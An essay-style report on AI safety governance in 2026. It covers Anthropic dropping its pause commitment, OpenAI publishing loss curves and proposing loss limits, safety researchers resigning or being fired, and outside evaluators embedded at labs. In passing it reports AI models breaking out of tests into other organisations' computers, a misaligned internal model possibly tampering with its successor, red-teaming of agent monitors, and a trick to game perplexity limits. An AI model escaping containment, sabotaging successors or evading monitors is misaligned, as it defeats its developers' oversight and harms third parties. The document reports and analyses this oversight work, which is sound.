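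Anthropic was also disappointed by Washington, where it said that politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to gain much traction. The federal government did act seven months later, with the White House accord of September 2026, which Basu presents as a response to an alarming run of safety failures. It was not prompted by a model crossing anyone's threshold. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws, and *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled because the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic had hoped that voluntary practice would lead to regulation, but here it seems to have become a reason not to regulate.

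### The dropped promise to pause

Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Many readers took this to mean that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. An escape clause in a footnote to the first version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the clause to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

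Version 3.0 dropped the commitment. As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could relax if competitors fell short. It now starts with weaker ones, chiefly the ASL-3 protections it already has, and will go further if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. For example, protecting models from theft by hostile states became a recommendation for the whole industry. In April, version 3.1 spelled out that Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit, but any company can do that, and the statement doesn't commit Anthropic to anything.

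In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness. It committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap's goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic said it would publicly grade its progress on them.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. He is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is hardly a neutral judge of the rewrite. He said he had never expected these policies to lead to a voluntary pause. He had wanted them to give companies urgent targets, test rules that governments might later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. The old RSP would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed thieves within about two years, and he saw no way to do that without something like a pause, perhaps for years.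 RAND, a research institute, had called its own highest security standard "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought that if Anthropic stopped alone while the evidence was still ambiguous, most people would conclude that it was raising a false alarm. But he said a unilateral pause might someday be the best way to warn people.

He also argued that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If finding a dangerous capability would force the company to stop, its staff had a reason not to find it. This is a real problem, but it arises with any rule that makes a company give something up when a test goes badly. The usual remedy is to have someone else run the test. Version 3.0 left most of the judging to Anthropic, which GovAI compares to a student grading their own homework. But in April, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report.

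Critics complained more about Anthropic's honesty than about its strategy. They said its employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that people had made career decisions on that understanding. They argued that if Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it disliked the consequences, it had never committed itself. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding, but said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. GovAI also concludes that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. But GovAI's researchers had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred that it back away from the promise openly rather than maintain one it wouldn't keep.

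The escape clause is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke the letter of its policy, but a poor one against the charge that it misled people. A company that gains recruits and goodwill from a mistaken reading of its promise ought to correct that reading. The episode also weakens Amodei's account of how recruitment drives the race to the top. A candidate who joins because of a responsible practice rewards the company for announcing it, and may well stay if the company later drops it.

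### Can the author of a norm weaken it for everyone?

GovAI worries that companies which modelled their frameworks on the RSP will use version 3.0 as an excuse to lower their own commitments, especially on pausing, without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Something similar may have happened before. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its escape clause, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may not have been copying, since both companies faced the same competition. But a relaxed standard should spread more easily than a strict one, because rivals save money by following it. A less cautious company can also now say that even Anthropic found the old promise unrealistic.

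A company that introduces a safety norm can do less damage to it once others have taken it over. Anthropic could not now end the practice of publishing safety frameworks, because California, New York and the EU would still expect them. But no legislature had turned the commitment to pause into a rule with a threshold that outsiders could check, so Anthropic could remove its own version by publishing a new document.

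### OpenAI publishes its losses

In November 2026 OpenAI went first. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's perplexity losses, measured on models that had not yet gone through the later stages of training. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. If it gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next in a text it had never seen, its perplexity is:

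exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better.

OpenAI's pretraining loss figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by 2 per cent a year before the change and 14 per cent a year after it. The test sample was small, and some of the acceleration may be a measurement artefact.

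Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify that. He also proposed common limits on loss. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Outsiders quickly pressed other companies to publish too. Ajeya Cotra of METR said she hoped they would, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on Anthropic and Google to do so. On 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that he was "responding in kind". Zarkesh had noted that OpenAI could not count on such reciprocity. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have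 followed.

Anthropic had the highest-scoring model at the time, so in this case the leader did the copying. That counts against Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". But the case doesn't show that a company could have done the same after it stopped training models. Such a company would have had no recent losses to publish and, like METR and Mowshowitz, could only have asked others to publish theirs.

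Disclosure spread in under two weeks, but the proposed limit has not spread. Kaplan said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A central one is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Lorica reports that Anthropic fears a limit would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they would use the waiting time to find better training methods.

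Researchers with no model to sell have raised similar objections. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could cheat with a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also expect companies to accumulate unused improvements during a limit and catch up quickly if it ends. They would still support the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because even a temporary slowdown provides more time and companies could amend a flawed standard later.

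### Cheap examples and costly ones

Practices spread fastest when a company could adopt them by publishing something, such as a safety framework or a loss curve. Publishing has drawbacks, as Pachocki noted, but it doesn't delay the next model. Classifiers are more burdensome, and spread to some companies. Restraint that would have delayed training or release spread only as promises, made in Seoul and in the EU code, and the companies kept most of the power to decide when those promises applied. When Anthropic delayed its training in November, OpenAI did not do the same.

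Visibility probably matters as well as cost. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, and METR, a newspaper or a government can embarrass one that hasn't. Restraint is much harder to verify, so outsiders have more difficulty pressing a company's rivals to match it.

This makes it hard to judge the race to the top by the practices that spread. The easier a practice is to adopt, the more likely rivals would have adopted it anyway under pressure from governments, evaluators or their own staff. The safety frameworks spread furthest, but Anthropic's example may have mattered more for the classifiers, because a developer had to show that it could run them on a popular product without seriously harming its business.

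## What leaving an AI company does to influence

Staff are one source of pressure on AI companies to adopt safety practices. Those who think their employer is taking unacceptable risks can stay and argue, or they can leave. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, by the economist Albert Hirschman (1970), calls these responses voice and exit. A customer can likewise use voice by complaining to the manager or exit by switching brands. Hirschman saw that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality, and would complain the loudest, are often the first to leave. But the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, since managers listen more carefully to people they might lose.

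Unlike a customer who gives up a bad brand, someone who leaves an AI company can't escape the effects of what it builds. Hirschman discussed this problem in organisations that produce "public evils", harms that reach members and non-members alike. A critic who quits such an organisation only moves their argument from the inside to the outside, where it may reach more people or none. Hirschman also described a trap for those who stay, who become more convinced as the organisation gets worse that they must remain to prevent something worse still. Leaving therefore gets harder the longer they put it off.

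### Rotblat left and Szilard stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of the year he had learned that Germany had given up, and he asked to leave. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of spying for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to discuss his reasons with colleagues. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure therefore put no pressure on anyone, and it didn't slow work on the bomb.

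The scientists who stayed on the Manhattan Project could still address the government before it used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Within days, four senior physicists advising the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July, Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project, gathered 70 signatures for a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first rejected publicly stated surrender terms. He sent it through official channels, but it apparently never reached Truman.

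People who left the Manhattan Project and people who stayed were both influential later, though neither group stopped the bombing of Hiroshima. Scientists who had stayed lobbied Congress in 1945 and 1946 and helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy. Rotblat, who had left, moved into medical physics. In 1955 he used Japanese measurements of fallout to calculate that an American hydrogen bomb was much dirtier than official statements implied. Two years later he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately. Pugwash often gets some of the credit for the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, and it shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat.

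Rotblat's place at Pugwash didn't depend on his leaving Los Alamos. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote much of the Franck Report, and Szilard both stayed with the Manhattan Project, and both attended the first Pugwash conference. That conference also took place more than twelve years after Rotblat left, which is too long to wait for an AI researcher who expects dangerous systems within a few years.

### Leaving OpenAI and Google, 2021 to 2024

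The most influential departure from an AI company so far is probably that of Anthropic's founders, who quit OpenAI in 2021. But they kept building frontier AI, and they gained most of their influence by founding a competitor. Their example therefore supports staying at the frontier more than refusing to build.

Paul Christiano also left OpenAI in 2021, but he founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Its evaluations team, led by former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes, became METR, which developed the idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. On 9 September 2026, Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He said the industry,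 including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but frontier developers could do a lot about it without waiting for one another.

Christiano spent more than five years away from OpenAI without losing his access to it, and he returned with more formal authority than he had as a researcher. But he was already well known when he left, having helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback. His return also suggests that he thought some things were easier to change from inside.

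Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company. By the end of the month, he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. His resignation made headlines around the world, but governments would probably have taken up the subject that year without him. GPT-4 had come out in March, and thousands of people had then signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Hinton also said Google had behaved responsibly, so his warnings were about the technology rather than his employer's conduct.

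Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, saying the company had prioritized "shiny products" over AI safety (Goldman and Kahn 2024). That month, OpenAI disbanded his Superalignment team, which worked on making smarter-than-human AI safe. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the team had never received the computing power OpenAI promised it. Leike soon joined Anthropic, much as one of Hirschman's dissatisfied customers would switch to a competitor. Amodei thinks recruitment rewards responsible companies in this way.

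Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, left in October 2024, and the company broke up his team. In March 2025 he accused OpenAI of using a post about safety to rewrite its history. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the post tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was conclusive evidence of immediate danger. He would have found it hard to say this publicly as an employee, but OpenAI was also free to ignore him.

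### What OpenAI's leavers could say

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also prohibited them from mentioning it, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit that April, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After Piper's report, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to take back shares. OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat, and it released most former employees from the agreements.

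OpenAI reversed its policy within days of the report, which makes this the easiest to trace to its cause of all the changes that followed these departures. The reversal changed what critics could say but not how OpenAI built its models, and it took leaked documents and a reporter as well as a resignation. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. California's SB 53 later protected some employees who report catastrophic risks.

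Kokotajlo went on to co-write *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might escape human control, which the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read. Leaving gave him a larger audience, but he had been willing to lose his equity in OpenAI to speak freely. Colleagues who signed the non-disparagement agreement and kept quiet may have agreed with him.

### July to October 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the letter on pacing AI that Amodei later cited. By early September it had more than 1,300 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The signatories spoke out while staying in their jobs. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) reports that 394 of them worked at OpenAI and that Jasmine Wang, then an OpenAI employee, had coined the term "pacing".

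OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and Nolan attributes pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to the letter. But both companies were also investigating how their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers, which was reason enough to pause. The letter's clearest effect was to give people a phrase that executives were willing to use for slowing AI down.

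The signatories addressed Washington and didn't threaten to quit, which was their strongest leverage over their own employers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A threat on that scale could probably win a safety measure too, but those employees were defending their company's future and the value of their shares, and a demand to slow down would put both at risk.

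Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), published on 11 September, he doubts that there will be political will to restrain AI while outsiders can't see what is happening at the frontier. He thinks even holding progress at its current pace could be a win, and he notes that companies would currently risk antitrust liability if they agreed to slow down together. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access to OpenAI, and Amodei made such evaluators the first step of his plan. Benton wanted this, but his essay is unlikely to have prompted it within a day. METR's August report on the Hugging Face incident had already shown what outside investigators could do.

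Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September (some accounts give the 9th). He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and that chief executives' calls for a slowdown increased it further. Amodei published his call on 12 September.

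Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already made much of his change of course before Coxon, a junior researcher, spoke out. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that he said at Davos in January that AI was progressing too fast and called for regulation to slow the industry's leaders. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) lists him among the people who backed the July call for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also spoken out before Coxon did. Willison (2026) quoted him on 7 September calling the idea of racing ahead at all costs "absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

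Amodei is also unlikely to have devised a three-step plan for the whole industry in four days. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published it, and almost certainly affected how many people noticed it. The same caution applies to crediting Coxon with the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September to suspend AI development until a federal regulator existed. Reporters were already mentioning the bill on 9 September, so its sponsors must have been working on it before Coxon's post.

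David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he said AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, reports that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. It also describes an incident in which nobody stopped a training run until two and a half hours after a monitoring system raised an alarm. Robinson concluded that the push for safety had to come from outside the company.

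Robinson had drafted the current version of OpenAI's safety framework, so his conclusion is a serious criticism of what insiders can achieve. There is little evidence that his essay changed anything. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices, and it had paused its most advanced training in September, before the essay appeared.

### Three researchers who didn't choose to go

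On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. OpenAI said they had violated its policies by mishandling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

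The three gave their own account in a letter published on 8 October and in posts the same week:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said the company told him that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job".
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
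- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by humans. He said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared and had discussed the work with board members and senior executives. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

They also denied leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press. They said a rumour about a shared board memo was mistaken and that nobody had raised it with them.

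Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. But even if OpenAI was right about every violation, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outsiders. Korbak and colleagues wrote that internal rules for working with outside investigators were still being developed during the investigation. If staff don't know which conversations could get them fired, the safest course is to have fewer of them.

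In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with other safety organisations. In November, Pachocki proposed limits on AI development tied partly to progress in monitoring. His proposal was close to the second request, but the letter quotes him as already worried that this ability was fragile and getting worse, so the researchers may not have been the ones who persuaded him.

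Someone who stays has a voice only as long as the employer allows it. Wang had helped popularise an idea that her chief executive endorsed in September, and she lost her job within weeks. The case for staying usually compares an employee's influence with that of someone who has left, but it should also account for the chance that the employee will be forced out, at a time and on terms the company chooses.

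### Why people listened to Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, had also resigned from Anthropic with a public warning seven months earlier, in February. His letter said that "the world is in peril" and that the safety team faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counts at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that week. Sharma's resignation didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause about two weeks later.

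Sharma was more senior than Coxon and worked on safety, yet Coxon's warning got much more attention. So critics don't need seniority to get attention, though it helps once people ask whether they know what they are talking about. Hinton could get governments to listen largely because of his reputation, and Robinson could describe how OpenAI made its decisions. Coxon offered less inside information than his audience might suppose. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he expected the pressure of the race to lead companies to cut corners.

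Timing probably explains more. In February, attacks on real companies by AI agents were still mostly a forecast. By September they had happened, more than a thousand employees had signed the July letter, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon's message was also simpler than Sharma's, which was only partly about AI.

Coxon's resignation was also unusual because people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He also judged the risk from current models to be low. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Without these statements, a sceptic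 could have dismissed Coxon as a recent recruit who had misunderstood his colleagues.

Coxon's exit drew attention to his warning, and his colleagues' statements made it credible. If Hubinger and Marks had resigned the same day, they would have added to the drama but could no longer have spoken as people responsible for Anthropic's safety work. This complicates Bengio's appeal for researchers to leave, because someone who leaves may be more persuasive if some colleagues who agree with them stay. It also complicates the case for staying, since Hubinger and Marks were responding to a man who had quit, and few employees had been so blunt before.

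A leaver also needs the freedom to speak and, preferably, a new position to speak from, because an organisation can keep raising a question after the public has lost interest in a viral post. Coxon, who had forfeited his Anthropic shares but still held some in OpenAI, was leaving the industry and had no new job in which to follow up on his warning. Benton had a much smaller audience but was moving to METR, which examines AI companies. If companies give METR access, he may see more of frontier AI there than many AI company employees do in their jobs.

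### What leaving costs

People who resign immediately lose the ability to see unreleased models, read incident reports or object in the meetings where their employer decides what to do about them. Szilard's petition failed, but he could write it because he knew about a weapon that was secret from almost everyone else. Rotblat also knew about the weapon, but couldn't speak publicly about it until after Hiroshima.

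The knowledge people take with them when they leave also goes out of date. Free models soon match what were recently the best ones, so much of what a researcher knows about those earlier models' capabilities becomes common knowledge. Expertise and knowledge of how a company makes decisions last longer. When Rotblat analysed the hydrogen bomb's fallout in 1955, he had been away from Los Alamos for a decade and had to work from outside measurements. A former AI researcher could study a published model in a similar way, but not one that a company keeps private.

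Departures can leave a less cautious workforce behind, as Hirschman's theory predicts. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. He didn't think anyone had coordinated the departures and described people "individually giving up". Gizmodo lists further losses since then. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam later resigned, and days afterwards Johannes Heidecke, another OpenAI safety leader, was leaving too.

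OpenAI's shift towards products gave safety researchers a reason to leave, and their departures removed some of the resistance to that shift. Nobody can say how much each contributed to the other. Leike's move to Anthropic strengthened that company's safety research and weakened OpenAI's. A company can hire replacements, but they need time to learn which executives will listen and which old promises the company has quietly dropped.

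Most departures get no public attention. Nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, but the public learned the number only because Kokotajlo had refused to give up his right to criticise the company. The leavers we know by name are mainly those who had something to say, were free to say it and found an audience, so judging by their cases overstates what an ordinary resignation achieves. The influence of those who stay is also underreported, since an engineer who persuades a manager to run one more test or delay a launch by a week will rarely make the news.

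## Outside evaluators of frontier systems

People who leave an AI company soon know little about its newest models, but a few outsiders now work inside these companies without helping to build anything. If these outsiders can learn what the builders know and governments listen to them, people who refuse to build can have some of the influence that Anthropic attributes to being at the frontier.

The best-known example is METR, the nonprofit that helped devise the first scaling policies and that Benton left Anthropic to join. METR has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on incidents involving AI agents. In a three-week exercise published in March, a METR employee tried to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. A METR employee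 and a colleague from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered vulnerabilities the builders had missed.

### Getting inside

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved during development) as well as the final launch candidates. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, thinks tests of the final version come too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model still used only by the company's staff might also tamper with its successor. And some risks depend on the company's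 procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap. They are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company. Amodei wants them to check that companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how models are trained. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

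On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff access to its internal tools. They can use these tools almost as freely as its own risk assessors can, and Anthropic has no veto over what they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

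OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the nonprofit Transluce set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Arrangement | Team | What it can see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
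| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools and systems | Some redactions, but no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Redactions of confidential material; confirmation of what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | People OpenAI has approved, for six weeks | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected alignment tests | Redactions, further access, and a ban on publishing about internal-only models |

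If an OpenAI employee tells an Apollo evaluator about a problem, the rule on what staff say bars Apollo from publishing it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. But after the dismissals in October, employees may hesitate to raise problems.

Transluce will see at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but can't publish those results. The public will therefore learn nothing from Transluce about the systems it knows least about. OpenAI's board will learn more, because its Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano joined in September, will receive the unredacted report. Transluce also plans to disclose which requests for access OpenAI turned down.

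METR's assignment at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and it can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised on 12 September. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

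OpenAI measures the programme against a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the signatories pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Amodei says the Accord "advocated similar steps" to his own plan, but a pledge to partner with evaluators doesn't determine how much they may see. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI has kept this pledge. The Accord brought in companies that had promised nothing about evaluators, but it also gave OpenAI an easier standard than the one its chief executive had set 17 days earlier.

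### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's most detailed look inside a developer began before Anthropic announced the October arrangement. From 12 August to 29 October, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

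METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, though other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

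In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a more dramatic estimate of their own productivity, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an experiment can be quick to set up but still have to wait for a training run. Working inside the company gives people information but doesn't ensure that they interpret it well.

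METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over the company's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

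Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the compression of two years of progress into one. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even skilled engineers at a rival company could not have compared the public report with the private one.

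METR and Anthropic had already disagreed in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its February models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR accepted the claim, partly because of its own tests of the model, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to the review.

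METR's November findings may have had a larger effect. Five days after METR published them, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not fully accept METR's reading. It also had legal reasons to disclose this because it was about to sell shares to the public. But an outside report that investors could read must have made it harder for the company to say nothing.

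### The evidence nobody else can see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers where they depended on redacted material.

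The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up, which is a serious reason, especially for anyone who wants the field to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", Brinsa reports.

So METR gained much of a builder's knowledge but little of a builder's freedom to use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further. A government deciding how urgently to act would want to read that part first. He supports Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give lawmakers the evidence without revealing it to rivals, provided the lawmakers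 kept it secret.

Even so, the public learned something it couldn't have worked out on its own. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump when Mythos appeared. The scores of Anthropic's internal models made that view hard to defend. He adds that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, so access changed the minds of people who already studied the subject professionally.

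### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for a government that builds no frontier model. Britain founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department, so it doesn't have to raise money from companies or donors, and it can work with the security services on threats that a nonprofit would struggle to study. It recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. OpenAI has had the institute, METR and Apollo check its models for serious risks.

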